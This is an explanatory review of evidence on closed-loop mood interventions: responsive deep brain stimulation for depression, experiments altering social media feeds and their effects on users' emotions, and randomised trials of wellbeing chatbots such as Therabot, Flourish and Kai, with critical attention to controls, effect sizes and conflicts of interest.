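Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through wires implanted in the brain. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease, usually with constant stimulation. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021), Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues wanted to stimulate only when a patient's symptoms were severe. Their patient was a 36-year-old woman whose depression began in childhood. Neither combinations of antidepressants nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her.

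Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days to find out where to stimulate. The researchers stimulated one place after another without telling her the location or strength, and included sham tests. Stimulating the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, gave the most consistent relief. Stimulation through one pair of contacts there improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

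They also needed a signal that changed with her symptoms. She rated her symptoms 335 times over the ten days, while doing things that shifted her mood, such as recalling events from her life and watching films. The researchers made 35 recordings of her brain at rest, each 15 minutes long and at least an hour from any stimulation. They then used an algorithm to look for differences between recordings made when her symptoms were mild and when they were severe. Fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was enough to classify 77 percent of the recordings correctly.

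With 35 recordings and as many as 246 features, an algorithm can easily find a pattern that is only due to chance. But this pattern held up when the researchers tested it with the permanent implant. In 18 new recordings, the number of times the implant detected the signal predicted with 87 percent accuracy whether her symptoms were mild or severe, and accounted for 59 percent of the variation in her depression ratings. The phone-based model discussed earlier accounted for about a fifth of a person's day-to-day variation, even with diary answers.

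The site and the signal also seemed to be connected. Pulses at the site produced a strong response in the amygdala. Her symptoms improved in two of the tests with usable recordings, and gamma activity in the amygdala fell in both.

### Three hundred bursts a day

Surgeons then implanted a device designed for epilepsy, with one wire in the amygdala to record and another in the ventral capsule/ventral striatum to stimulate. For the first 74 days it only recorded, while the researchers adjusted the detector. After that, it delivered six seconds of stimulation, too weak for her to feel, whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold.

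The device detected the signal 468 times a day on average. Stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep, so the researchers capped it at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total. The count restarted at 7 a.m. On 81 percent of days the device reached the cap, at 7.40 p.m. on average, after delivering a burst about every two and a half minutes.

Her score on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS), a clinician's rating of depression, fell from 33 before the device was active to 14 twelve days later. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. Her own rating of her depression, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 77 to 23 by the morning after stimulation began and averaged 10 over the following week.

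Ordinary recovery is a poor explanation for a change that fast. Scangos and colleagues cite a one-year remission rate of about 3.5 percent for people with treatment-resistant depression who receive usual care. But her own ratings had a weak baseline of only three ratings from the week before. They had averaged only 26 during the ten days in hospital, perhaps because the test stimulation was already helping. The clinicians usually didn't know the settings but sometimes did, and the paper reports no period in which the researchers secretly switched the closed loop off.

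### Later patients

The woman was the first participant in the PReSiDio trial. According to the *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, the UCSF researchers had enrolled four people and reported immediate and lasting benefits. Undated slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, list six participants. Neither source gives scores.

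One phase of the trial could separate the effect of the closed loop from the effect of the stimulation itself. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)* lists three conditions: stimulation on, stimulation off, and stimulation on as an "active control". *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded comparison of closed-loop stimulation with bursts on a fixed schedule. The researchers do not seem to have published results from this comparison, and DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* shows the trial as still recruiting.

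Zhejiang University in China tested a closed-loop implant called DeepAxtiv, announced on 24 November 2026, in a larger group of patients. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded and five went into remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. There was no control group, and the researchers have not published a paper. The team's leader founded the company that plans to test the implant for regulatory approval in 2027.

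The team compares its response rate of 100 percent with an international average of 54 percent for deep brain stimulation. With six patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 54 to 100 percent, which only just includes that average. The patients may also have differed from those in other trials. DeepAxtiv personalises the stimulation site, tracks symptoms through brain signals and adjusts its own settings. In a Chinese business news report, *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* by 邹 (2026), outside expert Zhang Hongjian recommends testing separately how much each of these features contributes.

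Closed-loop implants for other psychiatric conditions have been tested in equally few patients. A review, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, found five studies with one to five participants each, and only one was about depression. *When neural implant meets multimodal LLM* (2025) describes the PTSD study, in which an implant stimulated the brains of two patients whenever slow activity in the amygdala crossed a threshold. Their symptoms fell over a year, but this study also had no sham comparison.

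### Constant stimulation for depression

Researchers have tested constant stimulation on many more people, and the results depend heavily on whether the trial had a sham group, in which people receive an implant but no stimulation. Krystal and colleagues summarise two sham-controlled trials that failed. One stimulated the ventral capsule/ventral striatum, the region that later helped the UCSF patient, and the other stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region involved in sadness. "Response" usually means that a depression score has at least halved.

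| Stimulation | Site | People | Sham control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ventral capsule/ventral striatum | 29 | Yes | 20%, against 14% with sham |
| Constant | Subcallosal cingulate | 90 | Yes | 20%, against 17% with sham |
| Constant | Subcallosal cingulate | 10 | No | 90% |
| Constant | Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and nucleus accumbens | 26 | Not in this phase | 50% |
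| Closed loop (DeepAxtiv) | Chosen for each patient | 6 | No | 100% |

*Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* describes the ten-person trial, in which nine people responded and seven went into remission within 24 weeks. In the 90-person trial, which stimulated the same region for about as long, only a fifth of treated patients responded. Surgeons may have become better at placing the wires, and a psychiatrist in the smaller trial saw each patient weekly and could raise the voltage. But the patients and doctors in the smaller trial also knew the device was on.

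So a small trial with no sham group can produce a response rate close to DeepAxtiv's without an automatic loop. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* cites another trial with a response rate above 80 percent after six months of constant stimulation. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* reports an average improvement of about 47 percent across studies. The UCSF patient's MADRS score fell by 58 percent in twelve days and eventually by more than 70 percent. That is better than the average, but some patients improve as much with constant stimulation.

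The failed trials do not prove that constant stimulation is useless either. The 90-person trial has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, and the 29-person trial is even less precise. Krystal and colleagues argue that patients need stimulation in different places, and that doctors could not find the right settings because improvement took weeks to appear. If so, stimulating everyone at the same site would miss a benefit that some of them could have had from another site.

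A more recent trial in Shanghai supports the view that constant stimulation can work. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes its design, in which 26 patients who had received at least six months of stimulation then had two weeks of active stimulation and two weeks of sham, in random order and without knowing which was which. Depression scores improved 9.8 points more with active stimulation than with sham (95 percent confidence interval 6.1 to 13.5).

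That is strong evidence that the current itself has an effect, though switching off a device after six months may cause withdrawal that worsens symptoms during the sham weeks. People who know how the stimulation feels may also notice when it stops.

Results for other kinds of stimulation are mixed. *Vagus nerve stimulation in treatment-resistant depression* (2025) reports a one-year trial of a device that stimulates a nerve in the neck. The treated and sham groups spent a similar share of the time in response, as measured by the MADRS depression scale, but several other measures favoured treatment.

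### What the loop adds

The UCSF patient's data suggest that the timing of her bursts may have mattered little. Before switching on the closed loop, the researchers gave her six scheduled bursts of six seconds each over about 16 minutes, and her symptoms improved. That is one burst every 2.6 minutes, almost the same rate as the closed loop later delivered on most days. A timer running from morning to early evening could have given her nearly the same amount of stimulation.

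The cap also meant that she got exactly 30 minutes of stimulation on four days out of five, whether she felt better or worse than usual. The loop could therefore adapt mainly by clustering bursts at particular times within a day.

Scangos and colleagues report that daily detections and symptoms rose and fell together over two months, more closely than chance would explain. But they estimated chance by shuffling the daily counts into random order, which destroys any gradual trend. Two series that both drift slowly can match better than shuffled ones even if their day-to-day changes are unrelated.

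There are still good reasons to think timing could matter for mood. Stimulation seemed to do little when the patient's symptoms were already mild, and constant stimulation may lose its effect as the brain adjusts to it. Closed-loop stimulation also uses less battery power. Parkinson's disease allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested both approaches in many more patients. According to *Disruption of parkinsonian brain oscillations* (2025), closed-loop stimulation controls symptoms about as well as constant stimulation, with fewer side effects and less power.

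If depression works the same way, targeting would mostly improve comfort and battery life, and most of the improvement in mood would come from the stimulation itself and from finding the right site. Choosing the site also personalises the treatment, but surgeons do it only once. The Shanghai patients may offer another way to test the loop. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that slow "theta" activity at their stimulation site tracked their momentary anxiety. Researchers could use that activity to trigger stimulation and compare the result with constant stimulation in the same people.

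### From text messages to electrodes

The implant had a much stronger effect than a program that sends messages. Stimulation changed how the patient felt within minutes, while StayWell's best category of tip raised mood by 0.03 SD. The implant also recorded activity in a brain region involved in emotion, so it did not have to infer mood from steps or sleep.

It also had far more data about one person. StayWell's algorithm got about 44 mood ratings from each user in 60 days, while the UCSF researchers got 335 symptom ratings in ten days and spent another ten weeks adjusting the detector. But the researchers did the learning themselves, and the finished device followed a fixed rule, as most adaptive apps do. The patient's recovery is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could do with a strong action.

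This approach would be hard to repeat on a large scale because fitting the loop to one person took two brain operations and a hospital stay. NightWare, which runs on a smartwatch, avoids surgery but has to rely on heart rate and movement, and its vibrations have not yet clearly outperformed a sham treatment.

A strong intervention can also do harm when the settings are wrong. When the UCSF researchers doubled the current or moved it to neighbouring contacts, the patient could feel the stimulation, and on some trials her response got worse.

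## Social media feeds and their users' mood

Social media feeds are the largest closed loops in use. Billions of people use them, with no surgery or prescription, and the feeds learn far more from each user than most health apps do. They usually optimize for attention, so any effect on mood is a by-product. In experiments, changing a feed has altered how people felt about the posts they saw, but average effects on general wellbeing have been a few hundredths of a standard deviation or too small to detect.

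### Engagement as the reward

When someone opens a feed, software predicts how that person will respond to each available post and puts the posts with the best predictions at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe the algorithm Twitter used in April 2023. It predicted ten types of response, including replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A simple ranking of this kind adds up the predictions:

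score = w₁ × chance of a reply + w₂ × chance of a repost + w₃ × chance of watching the video + …

The company sets the weights, and the user's responses become data for later predictions. These responses are collectively called "engagement", which a company can also use as the reward for a chatbot.

The score includes no measure of how the user feels, so a feed has plenty of data on behaviour but no direct data on mood. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), one video platform shows its average user about 400 videos a day. Over 60 days, that gives the platform about 24,000 chances to observe a response, while StayWell's algorithm received about 44 mood ratings per person in the same time.

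Small changes in a feed can also strongly affect behaviour. On the same platform, a campaign that altered at most one in 400 recommendations raised total use by about 2 percent and night-time use by nearly 15 percent in the week it ran.

### The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without asking them. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used this experiment to test whether people pick up their friends' emotions from text alone. Software withheld posts containing positive words from some users and posts containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

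The researchers then counted positive and negative words in what the users themselves posted.

| Posts withheld | Positive words, in percentage points | Negative words, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02 SD) | +0.04 (0.01 SD) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008 SD) | −0.07 (0.02 SD) |

People who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so a fall of 0.10 percentage points in the share of positive words means about one fewer positive word per person every five weeks. An effect this small was detectable only because each comparison involved about 310,000 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.004 SD.

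The paper prints the table's 0.01 as 0.001, and Kramer and colleagues argue in the conclusion that even an effect of 0.001 matters at Facebook's scale. The 0.001 is almost certainly a misprint, because it is far below the standard error and the published test statistic implies 0.01. They calculate that the effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That may matter for public health, but it does not make the effect on any one user larger.

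Word counts are also a poor measure of mood. The software treated a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a list, so "I was happy until this morning" could count. People choose what to show their friends, and someone whose feed is full of bad news might hold back a joke, or feel freer to mention a problem, without feeling any different. Adjusting to a feed's general tone would also produce the increase in positive words that followed when negative posts were withheld, which Kramer and colleagues cite as evidence that mimicry can't be the whole explanation.

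The effect on mood could be smaller than the effect on words, or much larger. Suppose word use correlates with mood at only 0.1, and the words changed only because mood did. A fall of 0.02 SD in positive words would then imply a fall of 0.2 SD in mood. So the experiment is good evidence that feeds influence what people write, but it can't tightly limit estimates of how much they affect mood.

Withholding positive posts also made people write 3.3 percent fewer words, compared with 0.3 percent fewer when Facebook withheld negative posts. Optimizing the feed for how much users write would therefore have favored keeping the positive posts.

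### The dispute over consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Many people objected that accepting general terms is not the same as agreeing to an experiment on one's emotions. Anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, so the sample presumably included people with depression.

Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, although the journal's own policy requires researchers to follow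 them. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been "fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

The journal did not retract the paper. The later experiments described below used volunteers, who consented to take part but may differ from ordinary users.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Removing the feed gives some idea of how much it affects people. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated their account for six weeks, and the controls for only the first week. The outcome was an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

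Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. On the interns' mood scale, 0.060 SD is 0.086 points, or one extra point about every twelve evenings. The average person who left Facebook would score better than 52 percent of the controls. The Facebook effect is less than half the 0.15 for adaptive apps. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes (Reason magazine, 2025).

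These figures measure the effect of losing the whole platform, including messages, groups and event invitations, so they don't isolate the effect of the ranking. People who left also knew they had left, and could spend the time on another app with a similar feed. If the controls still felt some benefit from their own week off, the comparison slightly underestimates the effect.

The average could also combine larger effects in opposite directions. A feed might cheer someone up with news of a friend's baby and then upset them with an argument, and removing the feed would remove both effects. So 0.060 SD is not an upper limit on what a feed could do if a company designed it to raise or lower mood.

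Some users may be more sensitive than others. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. Exploratory results often fail to replicate, and even within these groups, a platform can badly harm some people without the average showing it.

### How Twitter's ranking made readers feel

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected with the newest tweets from accounts a person followed, to find out the effect of the ranking. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets from each feed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from.

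Tweets chosen by the algorithm made readers 0.27 SD angrier, 0.12 SD more anxious and 0.09 SD sadder than the newest tweets did, but also 0.12 SD happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger, anxiety and sadness, on the theory that people return to a platform that makes them feel good. Ranking by engagement seems instead to favour emotional posts of all kinds, especially angry ones.

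Readers also felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm selected. For political tweets alone, the effect on readers' anger was 0.37 SD.

A chronological feed is similar to the fixed schedules in the health trials, so these differences are a kind of targeting gain, though nobody was targeting emotion. They are much larger than the 0.06 from deactivation, but they describe a person's reaction to one tweet, and the SDs measure variation in those reactions rather than in daily mood. Participants also had to consider their feelings about every tweet, while people normally scroll past many. The study can't show whether anyone was still angry an hour later.

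Changing the algorithm's reward might help. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, then built a new feed from the ten tweets each person rated best. The new feed produced more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed. However, this was partly because it left out tweets from the other political side, and it had only about twenty tweets to choose from.

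### Adding and removing hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changing a live feed changes emotions. The 1,256 participants used X, formerly Twitter, for ten days in the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed before it appeared. A language model then scored the political posts on eight factors, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and labelled a post hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

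After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group. People answered short questions inside the feed about how they felt at that moment, on scales from 0 to 100. The table gives each group's difference from its controls, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
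|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |
| Warmth to the other party, in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Warmth to the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Feelings of calm and excitement did not change. If anger ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of about 25 points, which is plausible on such a scale, the effect on anger is about 0.2 SD in each direction. This is some of the clearest evidence that the same simple system can make people feel better or worse, depending on its rule.

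These effects look more general than they are because of where the questions appeared. When the extension added a hostile post, it put any question in the next available slot, so people often answered just after reading the post. The control group answered in the same position without the added post. In the experiment that moved hostile posts down, the control group answered near a hostile post that the treated group no longer saw. Both experiments therefore mostly measured the immediate reaction to a hostile post. That would explain why adding an average of 11 posts a day affected anger as much as moving 85 down the feed.

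Such a reaction adds little to a person's average anger over a whole day. Participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Even if hostile posts made them 5 points angrier throughout that time, their average anger over sixteen waking hours would rise by only 0.23 points, or about 0.01 SD. For someone who scrolled for five hours, it would rise by 1.6 points, or 0.06 SD. The increase would be much larger only if the anger lasted after people closed the feed.

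In a survey after the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences in how often people remembered feeling various emotions while reading social media over the previous week. The experiment did not measure general mood. The change in warmth toward the other party lasted at least until the day after the experiment, perhaps because people can learn something about their opponents from a post and remember it after their anger has passed.

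Hostile posts did not clearly increase engagement. Time on X, likes and reposts did not differ significantly between the groups, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than non-political ones, so a feed that promotes posts with high engagement might show more hostile posts because it shows more politics.

### Longer experiments that measured wellbeing

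Two experiments published in 2026 lasted long enough for researchers to look for effects on wellbeing. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 people took part. Two rankings promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news or replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes.

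Participants answered the WHO-5, five questions about how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life over the past two weeks. The rankings changed the average score by −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.03. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but tiny.

The result is precise, but the trial changed only a small part of people's lives. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged eight or nine minutes a day in total on the three platforms. Their phones still showed the ordinary feeds. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the dropouts did not seem to differ between groups. Stray and colleagues also designed the rankings to reduce political hostility or spread news, so the trial does not show what a ranking designed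 to raise mood could achieve.

Some of the new rankings may have made the feeds less pleasant. Scores fell by 0.038 SD on an index of experiences such as useful learning, meaningful contact and upsetting posts, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. General wellbeing did not detectably fall, which again suggests that people can dislike parts of a feed without feeling worse overall.

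Stray and colleagues also report that the rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. They present these as averages for all five rankings, but the figures probably reflect only the two that promoted constructive posts, whose results are almost identical. One of the others reduced time on X by half a minute a day. A kinder feed therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, but the effect depends on the platform and the method.

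*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on subjective wellbeing.

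This experiment has the advantage of testing a real platform's algorithm, on phones as well as computers, but its estimate of the effect on wellbeing is less precise than Stray and colleagues'. Only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed. If the wellbeing estimate was about as precise as the one for engagement, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD from switching the algorithm on.

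Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's earlier recommendations. If the algorithm has led someone to follow accounts that upset them, a few weeks of chronological order will not undo that, so a trial could underestimate the algorithm's total effect.

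### Lowering mood on purpose

The two experiments that deliberately made feeds gloomier or more hostile did so for only a week. The six-month trial tested changes meant to do good. Nobody seems to have published a trial designed to lower users' mood over months, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one. The evidence on long-term harm therefore comes from feeds designed for other purposes.

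The short experiments also used the same rule for everyone. Facebook's software looked for words on a list, and Piccardi and colleagues' software looked for the same eight factors in every post. Neither learned which posts upset a particular person. One user might be unmoved by political insults but miserable after seeing an ex-partner's wedding photos, and a system that learned this could affect that user more with fewer posts. To learn it, the system would need some sign of the user's mood. Clicks and viewing time are doubtful signs, because people may linger over posts that hurt them as well as posts they enjoy.

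The effect of changing everybody's feed on a platform is also unclear. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that participants in such studies stay in their usual social networks, so effects can spread to people outside the treated group. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay may miss parties organised there, but this would matter less if everyone quit. Users may also change what they post to suit a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the reduction in political hostility larger if a whole platform adopted their methods. A ranking that favoured upsetting posts could encourage people to write more of them.

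## Chatbots built to improve wellbeing

StayWell's algorithm could only choose among ready-made tips, and even the best kind barely changed mood. A chatbot built on a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce fitting replies, can write something new each time. It could ask the office worker what went wrong on Wednesday and suggest a way to deal with that problem. If earlier programs had small effects because their messages were weak, these chatbots should do much better. One trial in depressed adults found an effect of about 0.6 SD, but it compared the chatbot with being on a waiting list. Trials that compare chatbots with other kinds of help have given less impressive or less reliable results.

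### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot by fine-tuning a language model on dialogues they had developed from best practice in psychotherapy, especially CBT. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes it as the first generative therapy chatbot tested in a clinical trial. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 106 adults to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. All had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

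For four weeks, the app sent users daily prompts to chat. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that the model received the conversation history with each new message, so its replies could draw on what the person had said before. Neither account mentions whether the model learned from how helpful its earlier replies had been.

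On average, people used Therabot for six hours, roughly the length of eight therapy sessions, and sent about 260 messages. One person sent a single message and another sent 1,557.

| Outcome | Effect size at four weeks (95% confidence interval) | Effect size at eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.58 (0.24 to 0.91) | 0.62 (0.29 to 0.96) |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
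| Concerns about weight | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The depression figures are the difference between groups divided by the SD of the changes, as for StayWell. They assume that the 142 people with depression were split equally between the two groups. The other figures come from the trial's own analysis, which may use a different SD, so the table doesn't show that Therabot helped anxiety more than depression.

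Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, or about once per thousand messages from users. Because the trial tested a supervised chatbot, its results may not apply to one that runs without supervision.

### What a waiting list leaves in the result

Dartmouth reported an average 51 percent reduction in depression symptoms among people who used its chatbot. Their scores fell by 7.93 points over eight weeks, which implies a starting score of about 15.5. Scores in the waiting-list group fell by 4.22 points, or about 27 percent if that group started at the same level, so more than half of the improvement also happened without the chatbot. The remaining 3.7 points would still matter to a patient, who would finish at about 7.6 instead of about 11.3.

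Without a control group, researchers can't subtract the improvement that people would have made without the chatbot. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a mental health chatbot and found that depression fell by 0.93 SD in ten weeks. By a similar calculation, people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 0.71 SD in eight weeks.

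Therabot's advantage over the waiting list may still come partly from users' hope and the attention they received. Users knew they had a new AI therapist, heard from it daily and then rated their own symptoms. Heinz and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by planning similar amounts of contact with both groups.

People on the waiting list may also have put off other remedies, but this probably didn't inflate Therabot's result much. StayWell's control group answered a daily mood question and wasn't waiting for a chatbot, yet it improved by 24 percent in about the same time, close to the waiting list's 27 percent. Any inflation would therefore have to come mostly from extra hope and attention among Therabot users.

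No trial seems to have compared Therabot with an equally engaging alternative, and pooled results for other chatbots are too imprecise to show how they compare with one. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials in university students, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD compared with no treatment or low-intensity help. In two comparisons with another conversational program, they did 0.17 SD worse, but the interval around that estimate runs from 0.91 worse to 0.58 better. The true effect against an active control could therefore be zero, or as large as the 0.41 SD measured against the weaker controls.

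The broadest estimate for generative chatbots is much lower than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found an average effect of 0.21 on depression and 0.14 on anxiety. The depression effect is the same as the pooled effect of adaptive apps on symptoms, but a more cautious calculation widens its interval to include zero. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

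Other meta-analyses have found larger effects on depression, but mostly with a wider mix of chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression and 0.03 on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports an average effect of 0.46 across 11 trials. It also estimates that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58, so the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot.

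### Flourish

Flourish, an app for students, whether or not they are unwell, comes closer to a full closed loop. Users record how they feel, then talk to a chatbot called Sunnie, which suggests an activity such as writing down three good things or complimenting a friend. The app draws on mood and past use to recommend activities, and on ratings of earlier conversations to adjust Sunnie's style.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use Flourish for six weeks or to wait. They analysed all students by assigned group, regardless of how much the students used the app. This approach, called intention to treat, avoids the problem in the NightWare analysis of frequent users. About 72 percent of students answered the final survey, with similar rates in both groups.

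At week six, positive feelings were 0.33 SD higher in the Flourish group than in the control group. The Flourish group had started slightly ahead, and subtracting that initial difference leaves about 0.26 SD. Three-quarters of this came from a decline in the control group, perhaps because the term was getting harder. The app may have done more to prevent a decline in students' mood than to improve it.

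On a scale from 3 to 9, loneliness fell by 0.48 points in the Flourish group and 0.20 in the control group, a difference of about 0.17 SD. By the same calculation, belonging, closeness to the university, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing improved by 0.14 to 0.25 SD more in the Flourish group than in the control group.

Negative feelings fell by about half a point out of 36 in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.933). Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly either.

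The positive results are somewhat fragile. Cachia and colleagues tested whether eight main outcomes changed differently over time in the two groups, and the smallest p-value was 0.020. None of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests, although the direct comparison of positive feelings at week six would (p = 0.002). Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

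Even if the gain in positive feelings is real, the chatbot may have contributed little to it. In the earlier meta-analysis by Tomczyk and Ewert, positive-psychology exercises in daily life had a pooled effect of 0.29 on positive feelings, about the same as Flourish with its generative coach. Flourish's exercises may also explain why it affected only positive feelings, since they concentrate on gratitude and social contact. CBT concentrates on distressing thoughts, and Yesil's summary and *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* report the opposite pattern, with improvement in negative feelings but no reliable gain in positive ones.

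### Comparisons with ChatGPT, therapists and workbooks

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a specialised therapy chatbot with an ordinary one. They assigned 147 adults to ChatGPT, no chatbot, or ChatMind, which leads users through structured problem-solving sessions. They told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot.

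After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores were 0.47 SD lower with ChatMind and 0.44 SD lower with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. The difference between the two chatbots was 0.03 SD, with an interval from 0.46 favouring ChatMind to 0.39 favouring ChatGPT. The trial therefore showed no clear advantage for ChatMind's structured therapy, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

It is less clear that either chatbot worked. Neither produced a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. Participants knew which group they were in, and the paper gives inconsistent dropout figures, ranging from 37 to 52 percent.

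In the largest trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with human therapists, or a waiting list. After twelve weeks, Kai users scored 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale and 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale than the waiting list. If the standard deviations are 4 to 5 points, both effects are about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Wellbeing also improved more with Kai than with group therapy or the waiting list.

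For anxiety, Kai's advantage over group therapy was 2.17 points, almost the same as its advantage over the waiting list. The therapy, up to 18 hours with licensed psychologists, therefore had no detectable effect on anxiety, so outperforming it was a less demanding test than it sounds. For depression, Shoshani and colleagues claim an advantage only over the waiting list.

There are other reasons for caution. Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), is dated 12 May 2025, about six weeks after the trial's stated start. Kai also offers journaling, guided exercises and human help in emergencies, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of conversation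 with the chatbot.

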